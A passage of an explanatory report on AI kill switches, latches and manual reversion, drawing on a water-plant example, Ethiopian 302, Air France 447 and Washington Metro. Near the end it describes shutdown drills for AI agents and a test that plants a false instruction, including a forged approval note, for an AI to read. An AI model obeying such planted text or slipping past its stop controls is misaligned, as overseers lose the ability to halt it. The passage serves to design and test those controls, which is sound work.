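| with AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall was about the same size after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive when they work without it.

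Critics pointed out that the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes over the same six months could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier or more tired doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Others doubted that such experienced doctors could lose so much skill in three months.

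The last row of the table shows that doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had previously found without it. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may well have lowered detection in both later groups. Loss of skill could also explain both declines if AI made up for only part of it. The study is therefore a serious warning about skill loss but doesn't measure it. The doctors in the study were also still doing the examinations themselves, with AI assisting, and an operator who has handed every dose over to the system gets even less practice.

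### Where manual control is impossible

Some tasks are too fast for people, whatever their training. NASA's experimental X-29 aircraft, which flew in the 1980s and early 1990s, had forward-swept wings and was so unstable that no pilot could have learned to fly it without its computers, which corrected it up to 40 times a second. If an error doubles every quarter of a second, a pilot who needs one second to respond faces an error 16 times its original size.

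Other tasks are easy one at a time, but there are too many of them for staff to do by hand. A water company that runs a single plant by hand has to choose 24 doses a day. If the same AI served 40 plants and one trip removed it from all of them, the staff would have to make 960 decisions a day, or one every 90 seconds. They could make fewer decisions by keeping each dose for longer, but only if the river water stayed fairly constant. The company could also limit each trip to one plant, unless the fault is in the shared model.

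Physical effort is a third limit. Large valves may need hundreds of turns of a handwheel, and the forces on an aircraft's tail at high speed can make the manual trim wheel too hard for a pilot to turn, as probably happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. In each of these cases, a safety plan that relies on reverting to manual control requires something that nobody can do.

Designers usually have the system revert to simpler automation that people supervise. The X-29 had three digital flight computers, each with an analogue backup. The A330's alternate law is also a simpler control mode, and even the aircraft's most basic law uses computers to move the control surfaces. At the water plant, a conventional controller could add chlorine in proportion to water flow, at a ratio an operator sets once a shift. The staff would then make three decisions a day instead of 24.

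This arrangement brings back part of Bainbridge's problem, because operators would again watch a machine that seldom fails. But they could predict what a fixed ratio will do next and check it with a pocket calculator, which they could hardly do with a learned model. Using a flow meter and a fixed ratio also avoids relying on a faulty chlorine meter, but it ignores changes in the water's quality.

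For some tasks, such as driving a car through a busy junction, fixed rules don't work and engineers have no other simple automation to fall back on. An AI that does such a task needs either a person who is ready to take over or a safe way to stop. If it has neither, a permanent kill switch only replaces the danger of a faulty AI with the danger of having nothing in control. The owner should check that one of these is available before installing the AI, since without them the AI may be unsuitable for sole control.

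### Practice

The driving studies show a benefit from very little practice. Participants' second takeover was about a second faster than their first, though this may partly be because they had learned what the experiment was about. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found better evidence in a flight simulator, where airline pilots who had recently done more flying by hand controlled their airspeed more accurately. Pilots who enjoy hand-flying may also be better at it, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

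Practice helps less when it does not resemble the real event. All three pilots on Air France 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. BEA suggests that they did not connect it with the real failure because the symptoms were so different. The real failure produced many fault messages, which the exercise had not included. Crews had also trained for the emergency at low altitude, which may have led them to think of the procedure as a way to avoid hitting the ground.

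Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or train regularly on a simulator. The first option would suit the water plant, because a moderate dosing error for an hour does little harm and the safety trip remains in place. One hour per shift, with three shifts a day, would give the staff more than 1,000 hours of practice a year between them. It would also take the AI out of use for 12.5% of the time and lose some of the savings that justified buying it. Operators could use manual control less on ordinary days and more during storms or algal blooms, when the dose is harder to choose and the experience is more useful.

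Operators also gain practice during a long reversion. After a week of choosing doses and seeing the results, they will probably be much better at it than on the first night. The danger is therefore likely to be greatest at the start, when they know least about the fault and the process.

### Staffing

The evidence for keeping more staff comes from cases, not experiments. Ukraine's engineers restored power because they knew the substations and could reach them, and Hydro's retired workers filled gaps in what the current staff knew. Relying on retired workers is a poor long-term plan because fewer of them remember the old methods each year. Bainbridge had already warned that later generations of operators would lack the skills that the first generation under automation still had from manual work.

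Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, three power-grid security specialists, argued for more people and simpler backup controls at the most important points of the grid. They described "Fred", a worker from an earlier generation who slept at the substation with a dog and changed settings when told to, according to E&E News. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefences "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure software. His objection is somewhat persuasive for attacks, which better software can prevent, but less so for an AI that fails because of what it learned, since patching the plant's other software would not correct the AI.

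An owner who installs an AI may expect to save money by leaving the night shift unfilled. If only two operators remain and the AI shuts down for three weeks, each would have to work 84 hours a week to cover one post around the clock. Neighbouring plants could agree to lend staff, or a contractor could keep people trained on the plant, so that the owner doesn't have to pay five idle operators. Such agreements fail when all the plants need staff at once, as they would if a widely used model were withdrawn.

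### Displays that work without the AI

Studies find that clear alerts help drivers take over faster, though estimates of the effect vary. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner with a request to do so than without one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that such alerts shortened takeovers by 64.7% and that displays in the driver's line of sight shortened them by 14.8%. However, a faster reaction is of limited use if the operator does not understand the alert.

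Air France 447 is a better guide to what the screen should show, although it is a single accident. The crew received many messages about what had stopped working, but none named the cause. They also still saw guidance bars from automation that no longer had reliable data. After a trip at the water plant, the screen should therefore show in plain words what triggered it, such as "chlorine meters 1 and 2 disagree", and hide the AI's recommendations until someone deliberately recalls them.

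The operators then need the raw information to form their own view. A single page could show river temperature, flow, the latest laboratory result and the past week's doses, with doses chosen by the AI and by people in different colours. The page should run on a computer that does not need the AI's server, and a printed copy of the seasonal chlorine table would still be available if that computer also failed. Operators should use the page every day while the AI is in control, so that they already know where to find the numbers in an emergency.

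## Whether and how the AI may regain control

On 10 March 2019, MCAS, conventional software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The pilots cut off its access to the controls but restored it about two and a half minutes later. The aircraft crashed south-east of Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A permanent cutout would have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down again, but it would also have left the pilots with an aircraft they could barely hold level.

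### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Two cutout switches in the 737 MAX cockpit disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They block MCAS, but they also disable the electric trim switches on the control wheels, so the pilots have to turn a trim wheel by hand. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA emergency directive on using the cutout switches required that they "stay in the CUTOUT position for the remainder of the flight", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's comments in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The directive therefore required the reversion to be permanent, but the pilots could physically undo it at any time.

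The flight recorder did not store the switches' positions. It logged the pilots' electric trim commands only while both switches were in the normal position. Investigators could use these commands and a click on the voice recording to time the reversal to within a few seconds. The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). One unit is one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

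| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabiliser for nine seconds, to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain counters it with nine seconds of electric trim |
| about 05:40:38 | the pilots cut out the electric trim, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 05:41:56 | the first officer, who has tried to trim by hand, reports that it is not working |
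| 05:43:08 | the captain says "Put them up", and a click follows |
| 05:43:11 | two short electric trim inputs show that the motor is connected again |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts a fourth time and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 units |
| 05:43:44 | the recordings end |

A permanent cutout would have blocked the fourth command, which began the final dive, but it would not have solved the problem that led the pilots to restore the power. They were pulling on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds, and the aircraft had almost stopped climbing. The stabiliser was about 2.7 units from its balanced position, and at 15 turns of the manual trim wheel per unit, the pilots needed about 40 turns to correct it. In simulations that FlightGlobal describes, pilots could not move the wheel above 220 knots with this much imbalance, and flight 302 was travelling at 340 knots or more. The Ethiopian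 investigators also had a crew try to land in a simulator in this condition with the cutout left on, but the crew failed.

Pilots can let the nose drop briefly to relieve the load on the stabiliser, then turn the wheel while the force is low. *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, a pilots' forum post about an Aviation Week article, reports that a US crew tried this in a simulator. The technique worked, but the crew lost 8,000 feet. Flight 302 was only about 6,200 feet above the airfield when its pilots restored the power.

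Restoring power to the electric trim could have helped if the pilots had then trimmed for longer. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the captain's earlier nine-second input had moved the stabiliser from 0.4 to 2.3 units, which is about 0.2 units a second. At that rate, about 13 seconds of electric trim would have corrected the imbalance, though the motor may have been slower at the higher speed. MCAS would not have activated until five seconds after the pilots released the switch, which would have given them time to cut the power again. Instead, they made two inputs of about one second each. A permanent cutout would have prevented their fatal mistake, but it would also have removed their best remaining chance of recovery.

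A more selective switch would have avoided this dilemma. On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two cutout switches could disable the automatic commands alone and leave the pilots their electric trim. The Seattle Times established this from flight manuals, as HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* recounts. Boeing combined the two functions on the MAX. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, argues in KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* that this deprived the pilots of a way to recover. If he is right, a latch that blocked only the automatic commands could have stayed on for the whole flight with little disadvantage.

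The investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian bureau named repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. It accepted that restoring the power went against the directive, but argued that the pilots could not have held the column until they landed. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. It believed the aircraft would have stayed controllable if the pilots had trimmed fully and slowed down before using the cutout. It also objected that the bureau had not examined why the pilots reversed the cutout.

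The French bureau, BEA, accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, but put more weight on the minutes before MCAS first acted. The false sensor reading had kept the automatic thrust control at take-off power, and the crew never reduced it. The effect of speed on the trim wheel is also disputed. The Ethiopian bureau found the wheel extremely hard to turn at both 220 and 340 knots, and attributed this to the pilots pulling on the column. But according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the Ethiopian bureau's own earlier trials had found that the difficulty grew with speed as well as with imbalance. Slowing down would therefore probably have helped, though perhaps not enough. On either view, the pilots' chances of trimming by hand depended on the condition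 of the aircraft when they cut power to the electric trim. A crew that cannot reverse a cutout has even more reason to correct the trim first.

### Reasons to keep the AI out

People who have just lost an automatic system are often under pressure to get it back. The captain of flight 302 tried three times to engage the autopilot soon after take-off, although the procedure for the stall warning then sounding was to disconnect it. The crew tried once more just after restoring the trim. BEA thought one of the early attempts, made below the airline's minimum height, might be a sign of stress. An operator at the water plant who is behind on samples at four in the morning has a similar reason to want the AI back. With a permanent latch, the designers decide beforehand, when they have time to think, whether the AI may regain control.

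Managers can also press operators to restore the AI, because manual dosing requires overtime and the people who pay for it may not be those who would answer for a contaminated supply. Operators who cannot restore the AI cannot give in to this pressure. But the same manager might still be able to order a maintenance engineer to release the latch, so the person who holds the key should not report to whoever pays for the overtime.

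If the reset is a button on a screen, an intruder who has stolen an operator's password could restore a compromised AI a minute after the staff removed it. A key that an engineer keeps off site would prevent this. But the risk is mainly a reason to have a reset that nobody can perform over the network, and such a reset need not take weeks.

Intermittent faults are the strongest reason for a long latch, because they can mislead even a calm and careful operator. Suppose a loose connection corrupts a chlorine reading for six minutes in every hour. An operator who checks the reading once, at a random moment, has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The Ethiopian bureau suspected an intermittent fault on flight 302's aircraft. Pilots had reported brief fluctuations in altitude and vertical speed when the plane was a month old, and the bureau noted that maintenance staff often find no fault when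 they investigate such defects. The NTSB and BEA rejected this explanation and concluded that an object, probably a bird, had broken the sensor.

### Reasons to let it back

The most common objection to permanence is that a spurious trip commits the plant to weeks of manual dosing, even if a technician replaces the faulty sensor within an hour. Manual operation also carries risks, which grow as operators lose practice.

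A less obvious problem arises if something else goes wrong during the reversion. Suppose the plant removes its AI in a dry spell, for good reason, and a flood follows ten days later. The river then changes every few minutes, and operators who set one dose an hour cannot keep up. An AI with a known weakness in warm water might do much better in a cold flood than hourly guesses. The pilots of flight 302 were in a similar position because they next needed the function they had given up.

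Designers could add an emergency override for such cases, but letting operators control it would make the reversion resettable again. Operators would have to decide under pressure what counts as an emergency, and the latch exists because their judgement may be poor at that moment. Requiring agreement from somebody outside the control room would keep most of the protection, provided that person can be reached during an emergency such as a flood.

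### A break-even calculation

A simple model compares a permanent latch with one that operators may reset when they like. Let f be the chance that the AI was faulty when the latch tripped, m the chance that operators would re-engage a faulty AI, and H the harm that would follow, minus the harm of the manual operation the AI would replace. The permanent latch prevents an expected harm of f × m × H.

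If the AI was sound, operators would re-engage it with probability g. The permanent latch instead makes them carry on by hand for the remaining T hours, at an extra harm of d per hour. Where operators would have left the AI off anyway, the two latches give the same result. Permanence is therefore safer when

f × m × H > (1 − f) × g × d × T.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. One serious contamination of the town's water counts as a harm of 1, and f = 0.3, m = 0.05, H = 0.2, g = 0.9 and d = 0.0001. The left side is then 0.003, and the right side grows by 0.000063 an hour, so the two are equal after about 48 hours. A latch is therefore safer than a resettable one if it lasts less than that, and more dangerous if it lasts longer. In the table, one number changes at a time.

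| Change | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| none | 48 hours |
| the AI is less likely to be faulty (f = 0.1) | 12 hours |
| the AI is more likely to be faulty (f = 0.6) | 7 days |
| operators misjudge a faulty AI more often (m = 0.2) | 8 days |
| a faulty AI does more harm (H = 1) | 10 days |
| operators hesitate to restore a sound AI (g = 0.5) | 86 hours |
| manual operation is ten times as dangerous (d = 0.001) | 5 hours |
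| manual operation is a tenth as dangerous (d = 0.00001) | 20 days |

With the original numbers, a three-week latch does about ten times as much harm as it prevents. It would break even only if the chance of a real fault were about 82%. The quality of the trigger therefore limits how long a latch should last. In the earlier example of voting between monitors, the chance of a real fault was 9% when a single channel raised an alarm, which would justify an 11-hour latch, and 77% when two channels out of three did, which would justify a little over 15 days.

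The model treats f as fixed, but engineers usually learn something while the AI is locked out. If they find a broken sensor on the second day and can show that it caused the trip, f drops sharply and the remaining 19 days do more harm than good. A latch that ends when someone produces specified evidence is therefore better than one that ends on a set date, as long as nobody under pressure to restart judges the evidence.

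The formula would also have been misleading on flight 302. MCAS was certainly acting on false data, so f was close to 1 and the right side was close to zero, which favours a permanent cutout however long it lasts. But the formula includes the harm of permanence only when the automation is sound. The cutout on flight 302 also disabled the electric motor, which the pilots needed even though MCAS was faulty. If a kill switch removes something useful along with the AI, its designer has to add that loss to the right side or move the cut so that people keep the function.

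### Fifteen years of manual trains in Washington

Washington's Metro kept its trains under manual control for more than fifteen years without building a latch to prevent a return to automatic driving. The trains had run with some automatic features since the network opened 50 years ago (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). In June 2009, one train ran into another and nine people died. The NTSB traced the collision to a faulty track circuit in the train detection equipment, which had failed to register the stopped train. Metro nevertheless ended automatic driving on the whole network. Although this did not repair the circuit, it gave control of the throttle to a person who could see the track ahead.

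DC Metrorail's train automation is conventional, with no learned component, so the case is less useful as evidence of how an AI fails than as a record of how an organisation and its regulator returned control to an automated system. Automatic driving returned on one line, the Red Line, on 15 December 2024, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024), and some trains overshot their stopping points on the first day.

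Before the return, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro, had tested the system in more than 3,500 station stops, using over a quarter of its fleet. WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* reported that stopping performance was above the required 98% and that no train had passed a red signal. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator, then reviewed how Metro had identified and reduced the hazards. On 9 December, it approved automatic driving at higher speeds for the Red Line only.

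Overruns soon became a problem. In an overrun, a train stops beyond the marker at the end of the platform, so some doors may not open onto the platform and the train could hit a worker on the track. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) records 133 overruns on the Red Line by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. The commission's *WMSC Meeting Minutes* (2025) list 217 in automatic mode and 21 in manual by 8 April. Because these are counts rather than rates, they don't show that automatic driving was ten times worse per stop. But Metro projected about 360 automatic overruns a year, more than manual drivers had caused in the previous year. Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* reports that about 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars.

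The commission refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to other lines until it had dealt with the overruns. WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025) reported that trains had stopped at the marker in 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops up to 3 June, which still leaves about 230 failures.

The earlier test could have revealed little about failures this rare. At a failure rate of one in 5,000, a test of 3,500 stops would produce 0.7 failures on average, and about half of such tests would produce none. The 98% pass mark was far too low to help, since it would have allowed more than 23,000 failures in the stops that WMATA later counted.

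Part of the trouble came from how operators used the restored system. Metro suspected two buttons in the cab, one that stops the train in automatic mode and one that cancels a station stop. On 31 December it told operators not to press the cancel button and to use the stop button only in specified circumstances, such as when the train had lost its programmed stop. It later began disabling the cancel button. After such a long break, few operators probably had recent practice with automatic driving, so people may need retraining when automation returns as well as when it is lost.

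WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* gives the number of automatic overruns on the Red Line over time:

| Period | All stations | Judiciary Square station |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December – 15 January | 84 | 9 |
| 16 January – 15 February | 69 | 20 |
| 16 February – 15 March | 46 | 16 |
| 16 March – 5 April (three weeks) | 13 | 2 |

On 20 May the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved a return to automatic driving on the Green and Yellow Lines. The commission said Metro had by then demonstrated that it was complying with the required safety measures. Automatic driving resumed there three days later. The commission's *ATO Inspection Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line* (2025) reports that operators had to complete training and carry a sticker on their badges to prove it, and that inspectors rode the trains on 30 May to check. All the operators they met had qualified, though the inspectors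 also saw one overrun. Blue Line trains were still running manually then, even where they shared track with automatic Yellow Line trains.

The commission approved automatic driving for the whole network in June 2025, according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, and later noticed another rise in overruns. It began tracking the 15 worst stations and expected WMATA to produce a plan with several layers of protection. WMATA now wants computers to run the Red Line entirely.

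It is hard to say whether Metro waited too long. Punctuality improved when automation returned, but there is no sign in the overrun figures that manual driving was more dangerous. In the model, d may have been close to zero, or even negative for this one hazard, in which case a long reversion does little harm to safety. It would do more harm at a plant where operators dose worse than the AI.

### Returning control in steps

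A plant can choose something between a three-week lockout and a reset button on the operator's desk, such as requiring two people to agree before the AI is restored. If each person independently has a 5% chance of wrongly restoring a faulty AI, both will make that mistake only 0.25% of the time. They would still restore a sound AI 81% of the time, compared with 90% for one person. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, a permanent latch would then be safer only if it lasted less than three hours.

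That result depends on the second person thinking independently. Flight 302 had two pilots, but the captain had 8,122 flying hours and the first officer had 361. The captain gave the instruction to restore the switches, and the voice transcript contains no objection from the first officer. Two operators who sit at the same screen and report to the same supervisor could easily make the same mistake. The second person should preferably work elsewhere, look at the laboratory results before hearing the first person's opinion, and be free to refuse.

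The AI can also return without regaining control, so that staff can compare its targets with their own. The table sets out a gradual return of the AI at the water plant.

| Stage | What the AI may do | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | calculate targets that only the engineers see | a target that would probably have taken the chlorine outside its limits |
| Advisory | show targets that operators may enter by hand | operators reject more than an agreed share |
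| Limited | change the dose by up to 10% on the day shift | the AI keeps reaching the 10% limit |
| Full | set the dose within the plant's usual limits | any new trip, which removes the AI altogether |

The hidden stage comes first because operators who see the AI's targets may start to copy them, and a high rate of agreement is then weak evidence that the targets are good. During the hidden stage, however, the engineers can't find out how the water would have responded to the AI's doses, so an AI that overcorrects its own earlier errors might look sensible as long as somebody else is in control.

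In the limited stage, the 10% limit must be measured from a dose the operator has set. If it is measured from the AI's previous target, the AI can raise the dose by 10% every minute and more than double it in eight minutes without breaking the rule. A properly designed limit greatly reduces the harm a faulty AI can do. If H falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the original break-even time drops from 48 hours to just over two hours.

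Metro similarly restricted its system by line and by operator. It also bars automatic driving in some abnormal situations, such as when trains in both directions share one track. Operators must switch to manual before they reach that track. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) covers one such event, on 25 August 2025, in which the operators of all five trains did so. A rule like this is easy to follow because everyone knows when it applies. The water plant's staff would find "take over when the river is unusual" much harder to follow, so they would need measured limits on temperature, flow and turbidity instead.

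### When nobody can trace the fault

Engineers usually restore conventional equipment after finding and replacing the broken part and testing the repair. Boeing went further with MCAS and changed the design. A learned model may have no broken part to replace, and its engineers may know exactly which target it sent, and when, without being able to explain why.

Engineers who can't explain a failure can still try to reproduce it. If the plant has stored the AI's inputs and an exact copy of the model, they can run the same readings through it. If the wrong target reappears, they have a test case and can vary the temperature or flow to see how far the problem extends. If it doesn't, they should suspect something outside the model, such as the network, or a version that the supplier changed without notice.

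Retraining the model on the case it failed is, by itself, weak evidence that it can safely regain control. The new model may handle that case correctly but still fail on similar ones, so engineers need to test it on related cases that they kept out of the training. It may also perform worse than before on unrelated cases. Engineers should therefore treat it as a new model and give much less weight to its predecessor's years of good service.

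Good behaviour in the hidden stage is also evidence that the AI is not faulty, but its strength depends on how often a fault would cause a visible error. Suppose the AI initially has a 30% chance of being faulty, and a faulty AI would give a visibly wrong target on a fraction q of days. Each day without a visibly wrong target then multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − q.

| How often a faulty AI would show it | Chance of a fault after 21 clean days | Clean days needed to reach 1% |
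|---|---|---|
| one day in 10 | 4.5% | 36 |
| one day in 100 | 26% | 373 |

Three weeks without an error are fairly reassuring if the fault was frequent, but almost worthless as evidence if it was rare. Conditions during those weeks must also resemble conditions on the day of the failure. If the AI went wrong in warm water full of algae, engineers learn almost nothing from an error-free January. They can fill some of the gap with recordings from past summers, though these cannot show how the river would have responded to the AI's doses.

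Requiring a full explanation before any return to AI control would be safe, but it might permanently exclude most learned models after their first serious error. Metro's experience at Judiciary Square suggests a less strict approach. In April 2025 the commission was still uncertain what had caused the repeated overruns there, and it asked Metro and the manufacturer for a written assessment. Metro's own update attributed the overruns to trains of one series falsely detecting a track marker. Automatic driving continued on the Red Line in the meantime. Metro stressed that the fault did not involve the separate system that keeps trains apart, so an error could put a train in the wrong place at a platform but should not cause a collision.

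The water plant could apply the same reasoning to an untraced fault. If an independent sensor and the safety trip can catch any bad dose before it reaches the town, the AI could return to the limited stage after a long enough period without faults in similar conditions. If one bad command could do harm that nothing else would stop, a fault-free period is not sufficient evidence, because no practical trial can rule out a rare fault. The owner should then keep the AI as an adviser or replace it.

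## Testing a switch that cannot be undone

A kill switch can have rare faults too, but its owner can hardly look for them by using it repeatedly. A full test at the water plant would trip the switch in normal service and lock the AI out for three weeks, while operators dosed the town's water by hand. In the earlier break-even example, each hour of manual operation added 0.0001 times the harm of a serious contamination. At that rate, twenty full tests would do about as much harm as one serious contamination.

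Owners of process plants already face a milder version of this problem. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that a full test of a safety function often interrupts production, but without one nobody knows whether the function still works. Testing the parts separately can avoid the interruption, but it doesn't show that they work together. If the trigger, the cut, the latch and the operators each do their job 99% of the time, and fail independently, all four succeed only about 96% of the time. The connections between them can also fail. A monitor and a relay may both work correctly on the bench even though nobody has wired one to the other.

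### Hidden faults and proof tests

A stuck relay shows no sign of the fault until it has to switch. Engineers look for such faults with proof tests and describe the remaining risk as the average probability of failure on demand. Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test the switch every T hours, finding and repairing every fault. The probability that the switch has failed rises from close to zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so the average is about λT/2.

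With one hidden fault per million hours, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| one month | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,700 |
| one year | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 |
| ten years | 0.044 | 1 in 23 |

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the conditions for using the formula. Repair time must be short compared with the time between tests. Real demands on the device must occur no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as tests. The formula therefore applies to a switch tested every ten years only if the plant needs the switch at most once every five years.

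The formula covers parts that wear out or break at random, but not design errors, such as a lockout flag that the controller never reads, which would make the switch fail every time. The value of λ is also uncertain for a new kind of switch with no service record.

Stewart (2017) warns that many people assume a proof test is 100% effective. Suppose the yearly test at the water plant can find only 80% of the possible hidden faults, and the rest are found by a full test every ten years. The average probability of failure is then 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044, or about 0.012, nearly three times the figure for a complete yearly test. Running the same partial test every month would reduce this probability only to about 0.009, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the test cannot find. Extending the test to cover more of those faults would therefore help the owner more than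 running it more often.

### How many successes are enough

An owner can also estimate reliability by counting trials. If a switch works 99% of the time, its chance of passing all of n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the switch works at least 99% of the time.

| Success rate to show | Trials needed without a failure |
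|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Live drills alone cannot prove that a permanent reversion is highly reliable. Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 drills if none fail, or 473 if one does. At one drill a month, 299 drills would take 25 years, and by then the plant would have replaced the AI and most of the operators. A year of twelve perfect drills shows, at the same confidence, only that the success rate is above about 78%.

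Equipment is easier to test many times. If one trip on a test bench takes five minutes, 299 trips take about 25 hours. But the reactor breakers at Salem stuck after poor maintenance, and only the first trip on the bench tests a contact that has not moved for months, since the contact will have moved five minutes before each later trip. Engineers should therefore record the first trip separately and run another after each long idle period.

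### Testing the trigger

CISA advises owners to try an AI on dedicated test equipment, then on a more realistic system with real hardware attached, and only then in production. The trigger can go through the same stages. Engineers can start by replaying a year of the plant's recorded readings through the monitor, which may take only a few hours.

If the monitor does not trip during a year of fault-free recordings, its true rate of spurious trips could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in ten years would take 30 years of such recordings without a trip. The plant is unlikely to have that many, and the older ones would come from different equipment and perhaps different river conditions.

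Recordings also contain few real faults, so engineers have to add some. They can freeze a chlorine meter's reading, make it drift, delay the network messages or raise the AI's target slightly every minute. Faults near the limit are especially informative. For the 737 MAX, Boeing's scenarios included a sensor error of 40 degrees and one below 5.5 degrees, too small for the software's comparison to catch. The water plant could make its two meters differ by slightly less than the trip limit and measure how far the dose drifts before anything else reveals the error.

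Even 299 successes with injected faults show only that the monitor catches faults like the ones the engineers chose. Engineers can list how conventional equipment might fail by examining each component, but they can't do this for a learned model, so the tests should include plausible wrong targets that have no visible cause. In a replay, the water also doesn't respond to the controller's actions. Connecting the real controller to a simulated plant restores this feedback, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the river is simulated.

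### Testing the cut

*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a shutdown drill for AI agents at network companies. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated tasks, including a message to a supplier and an account update, both queued. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. An independent check then establishes whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials became invalid and any tasks it had delegated to other programs ended. Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as sufficient evidence. The article is an opinion piece with no test results, but the method would suit many kinds of plant. Tsipursky applies it to water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

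At the invented plant, the AI could alternate its target between 2.00 and 2.01 milligrams per litre during the test. The difference is harmless, but a recorder can detect the pattern. Engineers would trip the switch and check whether the pattern still appears in the targets the controller accepts. They should measure at the controller rather than at the AI's power supply, because a backup battery may keep the computer running.

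Each way of removing the AI from control needs its own test. If the software flag and the relay contact act together, a working flag can hide a stuck contact. At Salem, a manual trip similarly hid a failure of the automatic trip. Engineers should also start a second copy of the AI after the trip and try to send a target through the operators' station.

The recorder has to run for longer than any stored schedule or credential lasts. A dosing schedule might last an hour, and some of the access tokens mentioned earlier last up to 28 hours, so a five-minute test would end before either expired. Even a long test cannot reveal a route that is not used during the test, such as one used by a contractor's program that sends a correction once a month. Several months of network records might reveal it.

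### Testing the latch

Engineers test the latch by tripping the switch and then trying to bring the AI back. They press every control on the operators' screens, restart the controller, cut the power until the backup battery is flat and install a software update. They should also restore a backup made before the trip, because it contains no record of the trip. The controller should reject the AI's targets after each attempt.

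Tsipursky suggests another test, in which someone hides a false instruction in a document that an AI agent has to summarise. The agent should treat the text as information, not as an order. Testers could adapt this for the latch by planting a maintenance note that falsely records an engineer's approval of the AI's return. The AI should remain locked out even if it treats the note as genuine.

Engineers can do most of this on a spare controller with the same software, without affecting the town's water, though the spare may have different wiring or settings. When they test the installed latch, somebody must be able to release it afterwards. But if operators can do that by selecting "test mode", they can also do it after a real trip. The person who controls the real reset should therefore also control test mode, and the controller should block test mode while a real trip is in force.

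Some equipment can test itself. According to the FAA, the redesigned 737 MAX software checks at power-up and after every landing that the switches that can block a faulty computer's stabiliser commands are available. Maintenance staff also check an MCAS signal every 6,000 flight hours. If hidden faults occur at a rate of one per million hours, testing every 6,000 hours gives an average failure probability of three in a thousand, while testing after every two-hour flight gives one in a million. However, an automatic test can find only the faults it was designed to detect.

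A test that lasts an afternoon also misses events that happen only during a longer lockout, such as a scheduled restart or an expiring security certificate. Engineers can trigger some of these events early by changing the clock on the spare controller. If the latch works by destroying a fuse, they can blow 299 fuses from one batch and install another from the same batch. These tests give good evidence about the batch but not about the wiring around the installed fuse.

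### How Boeing and the FAA tested the 737 MAX

The redesigned 737 MAX can disable MCAS for the rest of a flight, so its testers had to find out what happens when MCAS fails and whether pilots can fly without it. MCAS is conventional software rather than AI, but tests of this kind are rarely so well documented. Boeing produced most of the evidence. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own.

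Four airline crews, each with a captain and a first officer, flew an engineering simulator. Three crews were from the United States. Boeing chose seven failure scenarios that crews would find hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted them. The scenarios included a sensor vane that broke off during take-off, and a flight control computer that sent a false trim command while its monitor tripped wrongly. Each crew faced at least four scenarios, and nobody told the pilots what to do.

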